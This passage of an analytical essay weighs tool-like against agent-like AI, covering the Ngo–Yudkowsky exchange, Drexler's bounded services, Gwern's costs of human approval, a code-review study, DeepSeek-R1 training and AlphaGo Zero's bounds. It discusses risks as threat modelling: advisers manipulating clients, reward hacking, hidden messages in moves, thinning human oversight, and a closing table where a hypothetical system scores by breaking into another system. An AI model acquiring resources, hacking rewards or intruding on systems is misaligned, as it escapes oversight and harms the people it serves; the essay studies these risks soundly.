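In September 2021 Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky argued about such systems in a long written exchange. Ngo was optimistic partly because of games. His summary in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* begins by observing that AI systems had met several great challenges, including chess, with much less generality than people had expected them to need. The website of If Anyone Builds It predicts the opposite, that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Chess engines became far more effective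 over several decades without behaving more like agents outside chess, but their training never rewarded such behavior.

Ngo proposed a planner that receives a goal and a description of a real or invented situation, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal there. It would reason about what would work without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but doubted that training would reliably produce such a planner. Developers could reward a system for good plans in hypothetical situations and still get one that had goals about real ones. He also pointed out that a plan that would harm its users in an imagined situation might harm them in reality too.

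Ngo replied that a plan might contain a part that helps whoever carries it out and a part that works against them. He suggested that developers could perhaps keep the second part small, for example by having the planner give only a broad outline. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping that a potion has separate good and bad parts and that one can keep only the good part. He thought the danger came from the ability to plan, which both the helpful and harmful parts depend on.

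Nate Soares, who moderated, expected some readers to object that the planner only describes plans, whereas an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the agent. Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky in 2011, but Yudkowsky also claimed that if so small a change makes the planner dangerous, its plans are probably dangerous already.

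Chess engines show that this inference needs another premise. A program that displays its best move is also one line of code away from a program that plays it, and neither is dangerous, because a chess move can't do much. The danger depends on what a plan can contain and on whether the user can check it. Yudkowsky had in mind plans that only a superintelligence could produce, such as a design for microscopic machines that would destroy the world's most powerful computer chips to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Few people could tell from the design whether the machines would do anything else.

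Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he had found Drexler's case for narrow systems convincing when he first read it, but that Yudkowsky's reply had changed his mind. He imagined asking a perfect text predictor to continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence in our present situation. To continue the story correctly, the predictor would have to work out what such an agent would do. Connecting its predictions to something that carries them out would produce the agent. Alexander thought this less alarming than many other scenarios, since the predictor is not trying to make the connection. He understood Yudkowsky to fear that training might make the connection by accident, if a system that acted on its predictions earned more reward.

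Removing the explicit search from such a system may not remove the danger. Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat whose brain changes slightly when it fails to catch a mouse, so that it may react differently next time without planning anything. Its reactions all help it catch mice because past hunts have shaped them. The searchless chess network, a cleaner example, runs no tree search, but its moves help it win because Stockfish's search supplied the training labels. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that Leela's network internally represents likely later moves even without a search program.

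### Advice that does not depend on being accepted

Drexler accepts that an adviser can be dangerous if its developers optimise it for results. Advice produces results only if somebody follows it, so the adviser would do better by making its advice hard to refuse. He proposes scoring each piece of advice by what would happen if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to do so.

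Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a client who follows it and plan B is worth 8. After an honest description, the client would accept A half the time and B 90% of the time. An adviser optimised for results scores A at 5 and B at 7.2, so it recommends B, the worse plan. If hiding A's drawbacks made the client certain to accept it, A's score would rise to 10. Under Drexler's rule, A scores 10 and B scores 8 however the adviser describes them, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the client.

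The rule removes one reason for manipulation but does not make the plans safe. A plan that hands control to an AI agent, like the one in *Tools want to become agents*, may score very well if the client follows it. Drexler says that avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. The rule also assumes that training produces a system that follows it, which Yudkowsky doubted about Ngo's planner. Drexler also expects competition to favour appealing advice over good advice, much as it already does with news, unless something counteracts this.

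### What approval costs

Gwern's economic argument against human approval uses Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to show how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to work that someone makes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time cuts the total time by 10% and raises output by about 11%, not by at most 10% as Gwern says.

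Now suppose each cycle consists of one minute of work by a machine and one minute of approval by a person. The machine's share, *p*, is one half, so improving the machine can at most double output. The table shows what happens as the machine gets faster while approval still takes a minute.

| Speed of the machine | Output compared with the start | Share of each cycle spent on approval | Gain from removing approval at this point |
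|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 91% | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 | 99% | 101 times |

The last column supports Gwern's claim that the incentive to remove people grows as AI improves. An owner who keeps the human check gives up half of the possible output at the start, and 99% of it with the fastest machine. An agent might then be worth using even if it makes more mistakes than the supervised system.

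But the calculation assumes that someone approves every step before the next one can start. If the machine works on other tasks while it waits, the owner can increase total output by hiring more reviewers, although each task still takes just as long. People can also approve larger pieces of work. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each takes the machine 0.6 seconds and a person one minute to approve. The project takes 101 minutes if the person approves every step separately, but only two if they approve a single plan for the whole project in one minute. Even if judging the plan takes 20 minutes, the project is finished in 21. However, a reviewer who approves only the plan no longer sees how the machine carries out each step.

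Drexler distinguishes between people who take part in a process, people who guide it by setting its objectives, and people who monitor it so that they can intervene. Only participation necessarily slows the process. AlphaGo Zero's training is an extreme case of training without human participation, since nobody approved any of the moves. Drexler applies the distinction to basic AI research, which he thinks need not affect the outside world directly. Monitoring is less reassuring when a system acts in the world, because it may do some harm before anyone notices.

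### Fast decisions and important decisions

Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. He argues that if a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, a trading firm would lose to competitors without that delay. He adds that the lack of supervision makes failures hard to stop. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes.

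Drexler concedes this example. He calls such decisions tactical, along with missile guidance and vehicle control. In these cases he expects people to hand control to machines, because refusing would mean losing. He argues that strategic decisions are different because they guide actions over a long period and their quality matters more than their speed. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

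Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy. Planners have revised it over decades, but it provides for an overwhelming response within minutes. People can therefore decide slowly and in advance how a system should react quickly. In a sudden crisis, a leader could still look through a short list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler expects that situations will rarely require an entirely new strategy in less time than that. He concludes that giving up strategic control would bring increasing risks and diminishing benefits, and that leaders will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

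Drexler and Gwern therefore agree about trading but disagree about how far the example generalizes. Drexler seems right that a firm can let a program choose each trade while people decide how much money it may risk. A minute's delay in that decision costs the firm almost nothing. Amdahl's law doesn't undermine his argument, because the human decision is outside the fast trading cycle.

Drexler's argument is weaker on whether the person's choice will remain a real check. Gwern points to drivers who follow their navigation system without thinking, and to American drone operators, whose approval, he says, is becoming a formality under the pressure of work. A person who nearly always accepts the first recommendation gets little practice in judging when to refuse it. Leaders could keep their formal authority over strategy and still become as passive as those drivers. Drexler answers that finding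 out what people want is part of the work, so good oversight improves the product. This is convincing for the design of a house, where the client will notice an unwanted wall, but less convincing when the client can't judge the result.

### Human review at a software company

Software companies already have an approval step that researchers can measure. Colleagues usually review a developer's proposed code change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

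By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for all of the increase. The gain was 46% in a stricter comparison that adjusted for changes affecting everyone in the same month.

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

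By these figures, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before, while the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. When approval became the slow step, the company got people to approve more changes, then let much of the additional work go ahead without their approval. Towards the end of the study, it also began to approve some changes automatically. This is close to what Gwern predicted, in a business where a delay of a few hours is seldom as costly as it is in trading.

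He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-authored changes were as likely to be accepted as others. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance and drew about 9% more human comments, but did not need more rounds of revision. Other research they cite found that people accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones, so this company's experience may be unusually good. The study's measures would also miss many bugs, security problems and code that becomes hard to maintain.

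The study did not record who decided what the company should build, so its results don't show that machines took over Drexler's strategic decisions. Reviewers were judging finished code. Of all kinds of approval, this should survive best as machines get faster, since nobody has to approve each line as the system writes it. Yet at this company, review failed to keep up within a year. The official target counted only completed changes, so skipping a review avoided any delay that a careful one could cause. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human approval.

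## Does the advantage seen in games appear in open-ended work?

The rules of Go determine who has won and let a computer simulate the game exactly. Each game takes so little computation that AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million of them in 72 hours. Open-ended work often lacks these conditions. A reviewer at a software company can approve code with a bug that nobody notices for months. A company testing a new business strategy can't simulate its customers exactly, a trial might take three months, and its managers may still disagree about the result.

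Gwern's claim that acting makes a system more intelligent would matter much less if it held only for problems like Go. Language models are the best test so far, because people use them for very different kinds of work, and developers have trained them both on text prediction and with reinforcement learning.

### From games to text

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind and OpenAI moved on to harder games, StarCraft II for DeepMind and Dota 2 for OpenAI. OpenAI's program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game, in April 2019. It could only play Dota, although researchers could hope that richer simulated worlds would teach broader skills. The first AI systems that could do many kinds of work came from a different method.

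During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. This requires no simulator or reward, because the text contains the right answer at every step. Predicting well can require a lot of knowledge. A model that can solve an equation will better predict the last line of a worked solution, and one that knows some chemistry will better predict the next sentence of a chemistry textbook. GPT-3, trained this way, could translate, answer factual questions and write short programs.

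GPT-3 was a setback for Gwern's argument, since one of the most versatile systems of its day had learned from fixed data without acting. He could reply that people had done the acting for it. A chemistry paper reports experiments that someone chose and carried out, and a programming forum is full of code that people ran and corrected. GPT-3 learned from these records much as the chess network learned from Stockfish's evaluations. This explains why prediction worked so well, but it also implies that a model can learn a great deal without exploring anything itself if people have already explored the subject and written down what they found.

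The computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to Gwern's essay on similar grounds. He thinks training a large model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He calls the pretrained model a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and the further training that turns it into a chatbot a light adapter. He estimated that the pretrained model accounted for 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022. He still accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't insist that a person approve every decision.

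However, a stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of what it contributes. The first AlphaGo's policy network trained by imitation for three weeks, and one day of self-play then greatly improved it. Barak's figure shows where the developers used their computing power, but it doesn't show how much worse the system would be without its adapter.

Gwern later added a remark to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Prompted by GPT-3's skill at playing the part of agents, he wrote that "imitation learning is (batch) reinforcement learning too". Batch reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record of actions and rewards, without any new trials. His example is the Decision Transformer, a model introduced in 2021. It trains on recorded sequences of actions, each labelled with the reward still to come. If the recorded games ended with 10, 50 and 90 points, the model learns how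 play tends to go in each kind of game. To get good play, a user asks it to continue a game that will end with 90 points, which it does only by predicting what a skilled player would do.

The remark is correct about what such models can do, but it blurs the distinction at the start of his essay, where learning from fixed data is part of what makes a system a tool. If the same training also counts as reinforcement learning, then GPT-3's success supports both sides. Gwern and Barak can still disagree about whether a system needs to collect new data through its own actions, which a Decision Transformer doesn't do during training. They are closer than they seem even on this question, because Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it for learning to control complex things, which leaves plenty of room for the kind of tool Barak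 compares to a forklift.

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section in light of language models. He thought they strengthened his distinction between learning and competence, because a model could now learn a great deal without pursuing a goal or taking any action. He also became less worried about reinforcement learning in lifelike environments, since a system could learn most of what it knows about the world from text and need such training only for particular tasks. But he was concerned that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also imitate a dangerous agent if asked.

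### Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers

By 2025, developers had returned to reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clean example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a model called R1-Zero by taking a base model, which has only been pretrained, and training it directly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, but R1-Zero's base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped only the stage that usually follows pretraining, in which a model imitates worked examples of good answers.

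At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked mathematics answers by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming contest answers by running the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but no part of the reward was based on the quality of the reasoning itself.

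Training then compared the 16 answers to the same question. Each answer received a score, which the researchers call its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Leave the format reward aside, and suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If only one answer is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

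If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. At one success in 10,000 tries, the chance falls to 0.16%. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Guo and colleagues found this in early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which did not improve meaningfully at competition mathematics. Larger models improved substantially.

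R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, roughly as many as the games AlphaGo Zero played in its first 72 hours. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. The average human competitor scored well below both 77.9% and 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although no one had given it examples to copy at this stage.

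Some of these habits may have come from pretraining. Guo and colleagues report that the text used to train the base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this data helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

The figures also provide a rough check of Barak's forklift analogy. Even if every answer had reached DeepSeek's maximum length, R1-Zero would have written about 210 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, or 1.4% of the number in its pretraining data. Token counts are an imperfect measure of computation, because reinforcement learning has to generate text as well as learn from it, but pretraining must still have used most of the computation. Barak was right about the proportions, at least for this model, but reinforcement learning multiplied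 its mathematics score by five, which isn't a minor addition. The proportions may also change as developers do more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's results were weaker where the work was less like Go. Software engineering tasks can have clear tests, but these took so long to run that the company made little use of reinforcement learning there, and R1 was not much better at such tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model. Writing has no reliable automatic test. In Go the rules determine the winner, but for general requests the researchers trained another model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward. They applied this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer encouraged reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well.

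### Why AlphaGo's search did not carry over

AlphaGo Zero learned mostly by copying its own tree search. DeepSeek tried something similar by having a model divide its reasoning into steps and running a tree search over them, with a value model to judge which lines of reasoning looked promising. It then trained both models on the answers the search found, intending to repeat the process as the models improved.

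Guo and colleagues give two reasons why this failed at a large scale. First, there are too many possible continuations to search. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, a passage of 77 tokens, perhaps three sentences, has about as many possible versions as there are sequences of moves in a typical Go game. The researchers limited how far the search could extend at each step to keep it manageable, but it could then get stuck on a solution only slightly better than its neighbours. Second, they found it very hard to train a good value model for unfinished reasoning, so DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle in which AlphaGo's value network made each round of search better than the last.

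The difficulty of judging unfinished work seems a more serious obstacle than the number of possible continuations. Go also has far too many continuations to examine, but AlphaGo's policy network excluded most of them from the search. Language models similarly give almost no probability to nonsense. But a half-finished Go game has a definite position to evaluate, whereas half a proof may look hopeless until someone finds the missing idea. DeepSeek's researchers also found it difficult to define a single step of general reasoning, let alone check whether it was right.

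They did not conclude that tree search could never work for language models, and others have continued to try. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a method that uses tree search during reinforcement learning and treats each stretch of 256 tokens as one move. A solution of 16,384 tokens is then at most about 64 moves long, fewer than in a typical Go game. But each move now has an enormous number of possible versions, and the search can try only a few. Longer stretches made the search less likely to find a correct solution, and 256 tokens gave the best balance among the lengths the researchers tested.

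R1-Zero therefore resembles the self-play stage of the first AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. The model makes an attempt, learns whether it succeeded, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Unlike both AlphaGo systems, it has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay challenging. A fixed set of mathematics questions becomes less useful as the model learns to answer them, and the model may learn nothing from the hardest questions because it never answers them correctly.

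### New abilities or better use of old ones?

AlphaGo Zero discovered moves that no human had taught it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does anything comparable for language models. They gave base models many tries at each problem and compared them with the same models after reinforcement learning.

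Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. To estimate it for one problem, researchers have the model write n answers and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose two of ten answers are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of those choices include only wrong ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

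A model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. For example, a base model might solve the easier of two test problems 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time, for a pass@1 of 11%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier one 90% of the time and never solve the harder one, which would raise its pass@1 to 45%. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

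Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

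Training made the model almost three times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model. On the 2024 AIME, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

Lucky guesses could distort this comparison, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones. The base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for most of these problems. The same pattern appeared in programming tests, which a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass.

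A loss of variety, like that in the first AlphaGo's self-play network, may partly explain the result. It isn't the full explanation, because when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's answers more random to match the base model's variety, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

They conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding fundamentally new ones. Their results from testing six reinforcement learning algorithms under the same conditions are less clear. After 256 tries on the new problems, three of the six trained models did slightly better than the base model, and on a separate test of 500 easier problems, all six did. The differences are small, but they suggest that moderate training barely changes the range of problems a model can solve, and that the range shrinks mainly with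 longer training.

It is also unclear what counts as being able to solve a problem. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so with enough tries it could have played a perfect game by accident, but nobody would say that training merely brought out an ability it already had. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and reply that their base models succeeded within about a thousand tries, not an astronomical number. That is a fair reply, and it means the difference from Go is one of degree. A model that is usually right the first time is still far more useful to someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

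Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion within months. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many tries it had, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) instead counted an answer as correct only if another language model also approved the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every value of k they tried. Their result depends on how well the judging model recognises sound reasoning.

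The argument was still going on in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answered Yue and colleagues' question with a yes in its title. A curriculum usually works up from easier problems to harder ones, a progression that self-play provides automatically. Trying a curriculum is sensible because early practice can make successes on hard problems less rare. If practice on easier problems raises a model's success rate on a hard one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a group of 16 answers becomes about 90 times as likely to contain a success.

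The tests by Yue and colleagues therefore don't establish a permanent limit. The researchers say that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might remove it. They trace the problem to the same pretraining that makes reinforcement learning possible. Most answers that differ from what the base model would write are nonsense and receive no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar solutions. AlphaGo Zero could start with nonsensical moves because even a badly played game of Go has a winner, which gave the program a reward to learn from.

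Imitation did extend a model's range in another of their tests. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of tries. As with the chess network that learned from Stockfish, this required a better teacher, which DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to produce.

### Experience or explanation

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, renewed the case for AI that acts in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think language models gained breadth from human data but lost the ability of game-playing programs to discover things for themselves. They expect useful human data in mathematics, programming and science to run out soon, and note that human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They propose agents that learn over months or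 years from the results of their actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep.

This example has none of the three advantages of Go. No simulator can predict exactly how a particular person will sleep, each trial takes a night, and a bad night may have nothing to do with the agent's advice. Drexler's idea of pooling experience would speed up data collection, since 10,000 users would provide 4.9 million nights in about 16 months, but it would not make any single night easier to interpret. Silver and Sutton's proposal is most convincing where a computer can check the work. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more using a program that verifies each step.

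By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own and would learn to explain observations instead of acting on the world. One part would form theories about how the world works, and the other would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. People could use it in research, or to estimate the risk that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high.

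Gwern's objection to tools applies here, because a system that only explains existing data can't collect the data it lacks. Scientist AI could partly overcome this limitation by working out which experiment would be most informative and leaving people to run it, like the program that recommends which load an engineer should test next. The extra delay would be negligible for a biology experiment that takes weeks, but not for millions of short computer experiments. Someone could automate those, though, without giving the system any larger goal.

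The proposal has no working system to compare with agents. R1-Zero is evidence that learning from outcomes greatly improves a language model on checkable problems, and nobody has shown that a purely explanatory system can match it. R1-Zero is also evidence against the idea that experience can replace human data, because it needed trillions of tokens of existing text before its own attempts were good enough to learn from.

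### One system for many tasks

Language models are also a test of Drexler's doubts about training a single undifferentiated system end to end on very different tasks. In his 2019 report, he asked, for example, what inputs, outputs and measures of success would let one system efficiently learn both witty conversation and skilful driving.

One result he cites in the same report was already evidence for the opposite view. Google had trained a single translation network on 12 language pairs. Although it was no larger than a network for one pair, it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems, and larger multilingual networks later outperformed those systems. This suggests that training one network on related tasks can improve its performance on them.

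That lesson also held for language models, which handle tasks that have much less in common. Text serves as the input and output for all of these tasks, and prediction as the measure of success, which answers Drexler's questions about both. In his 2023 review, Drexler admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that one model could now converse, translate, summarise and write code. He thought this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex to build. He also thought a general model makes specialised systems easier to produce, because developers can adapt it to a narrow job with instructions or a little extra training.

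Comparing DeepSeek's two models is a small test of what happens when one system has to handle more kinds of tasks. Guo and colleagues started both from the same base model. They trained R1-Zero only on tasks with checkable answers, but also trained the finished R1 on examples of writing and conversation, and with rewards for being helpful and harmless. All scores in the table are percentages, and the last row gives the share of comparisons in which a judging model chose the DeepSeek model's answer over a reference answer.

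| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1 became far better at general requests and kept most of its skill in mathematics and science, though it scored lower on two of the three tests in those subjects. The two models' training differed in several ways, so the wider range of tasks may not be the cause. The results don't fit the idea that one system must do each job badly, or the idea that adding jobs never reduces its skill at others. R1 also needed different rewards for different kinds of work. Programs checked its mathematics, and separate models judged its helpfulness and safety. Drexler was right that one measure of success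 would not cover everything, but he overestimated how strongly this would favour separate systems, because developers could use several measures to train one network.

R1 works only with text, so it can't test Drexler's pairing of conversation and driving. Its network also isn't as undifferentiated as he feared. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 6%, for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Training determines what these parts specialise in. They needn't match anything an engineer would recognise as a separate task, so they don't allow the separate testing he wanted for his components.

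ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a harder test of breadth that also uses games. It puts AI systems into interactive games they haven't seen before. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

A general model that did well on these games without separate training for each would weaken Drexler's point that learning transfers poorly even between similar games. The evidence would be stronger if the games were unlike anything in the model's training.

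A score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what the model can see and remember. If a better harness greatly raised the same model's score, Drexler could argue that the skill came partly from combining separate components. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs the same harness for both.

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, but it keeps most of what made Go suitable for machine learning. Each game runs on fixed rules inside a computer, attempts are easy to repeat, and the software detects when the player has succeeded. A model that does well there can explore and adapt, which Gwern would expect to be valuable in almost any job. It is much less certain that the model could learn as well from a business strategy that takes three months to test, or that it would do that job better than a group of specialised services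 with the same computing power.

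## What kept game-playing systems within bounds?

Drexler counts Go programs among his bounded services, and AlphaGo never did anything except play Go. How reassuring that is about other systems depends on what the bounds were. AlphaGo Zero had at least five: it could output only legal moves, it was given only the rules of Go, its games ended, its weights stayed fixed after training, and its reward depended only on the board. These came with the game or with ordinary engineering, so DeepMind didn't need to add them as safety measures. A developer who moves on to another kind of task can therefore lose them without deciding to.

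### Five bounds, and what happens to them when a system has tools

AlphaGo Zero chooses among 362 options, one for each point on the board and one for passing, though the rules exclude some of them in any given position. Whatever its network has learned, the worst it can do on the board is lose. Its moves can also affect the people watching. For example, with about 250 legal moves available, each move could encode roughly one character of text, so AlphaGo's 75 moves in a typical game could spell out a short sentence.

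The rules of Go specify every permitted move in advance. A system with a command line or a web browser is much less limited in its outputs, because it can write a program to do almost anything the computer can do. Its developers can block particular commands and destinations, but they have to think of every route that matters.

AlphaGo Zero has information only about Go, so it would have nothing to put in a coded message anyway. Drexler argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. He allows that a system can infer some things it has never seen, but only within limits. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics without any knowledge of language, and a system could not learn from Go positions alone that data centres exist.

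A language model loses this bound during pretraining, before anyone connects it to the internet, because its training text describes computers, companies and tests of AI systems. The well-informed translation service that Drexler wants would also lack this bound.

The end of the game matters mostly because training assigns credit based only on that game's result. Suppose AlphaGo Zero had found a way of losing so strange that DeepMind's researchers doubled its computing power to study it. Training would still have labelled the positions in those games as lost, regardless of any later benefit, and the program would have learned to avoid them. A system with tools also works in episodes, since each run has a budget and eventually stops. But the files, accounts and messages it creates can outlast the run, and another run can continue the work.

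Fixed weights did less to contain AlphaGo Zero than the other bounds, because a program that never changes can still carry out an open-ended task. Fixed weights are the easiest bound to keep in a system with tools, since developers can freeze a language model's weights as easily as a Go network's. But they restrict such a system less than they restricted AlphaGo Zero if the system can keep notes.

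AlphaGo Zero's objective depended only on who won under the rules of Go. Many tasks for language models have objectives that look just as narrow, such as passing a set of software tests. But an objective that counts only the result doesn't stop a system from using things outside the game or task to achieve it.

### More computing power, and Minsky's chess player

AlphaGo Zero would plausibly never seize resources to play better Go, however much computing power it had, even if some sequence of moves would let it do so. More computing power would let it examine more positions, but they would all be Go boards. With unlimited computing power, it could search the whole game and play perfectly without ever evaluating a plan to obtain another computer. Training would not produce such a plan either, because it favours moves that win the current game, not moves that lead to better play in later games.

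But Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess can have a subgoal of enormous scope, such as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler reports the conversation in which Minsky said this. Bostrom later generalised the point, arguing that a wide range of final goals would give a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities.

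Both claims can be true, because Minsky's is about a goal and the other is about a particular program, AlphaGo Zero. For Minsky's subgoal to affect what a system does, the system has to represent computers as something that could improve its play, have some way of getting them, and have enough time for them to help before the game ends. AlphaGo Zero meets none of these conditions, whether or not one calls winning its goal, but its objective doesn't rule out any of them. If a system that knew about computers and could rent them received the same reward for winning, it would have a reason to get more computers.

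AlphaGo Zero's objective was clearly defined, but it did less to keep the program within bounds than that suggests. The program did nothing but play Go because it had no knowledge of anything outside the game and no way to act there.

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero more resources when it trained a larger version for about 40 days. People give resources to systems that perform well, so successful systems end up with more of them even if no system plans for it. Drexler calls this kind of tendency a "tropism" and warns against treating it as the will of a single agent. His warning seems right about AlphaGo Zero, since DeepMind alone decided to provide the extra resources.

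### Whether optimisation removes planning outside the task

Drexler accepts Minsky's point for open-ended goals but doubts that it applies to bounded tasks. He notes that Bostrom's argument concerns agents whose final goals are about the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and would have none however intelligent it became. Acquiring resources for the long term would waste effort, and optimisation tends to remove waste. He therefore expects components optimised for a bounded task to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He compares them to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because the features needed to carry them would slow it down.

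His argument requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that developers penalize the system both for the resources it uses and for unintended effects that matter to people. Suppose a hypothetical system earns 100 points for completing a task and loses points for the computing it uses, but not for the trouble it causes elsewhere. Its score then gives it no reason to avoid that trouble.

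| Task and approach | Chance of success | Cost of computing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, done as intended | 60% | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary task, after first acquiring more computers | 70% | 40 | 30 |
| Impossible task, attempted as intended | 0% | 10 | −10 |
| Impossible task, by breaking into another system | 20% | 15 | 5 |

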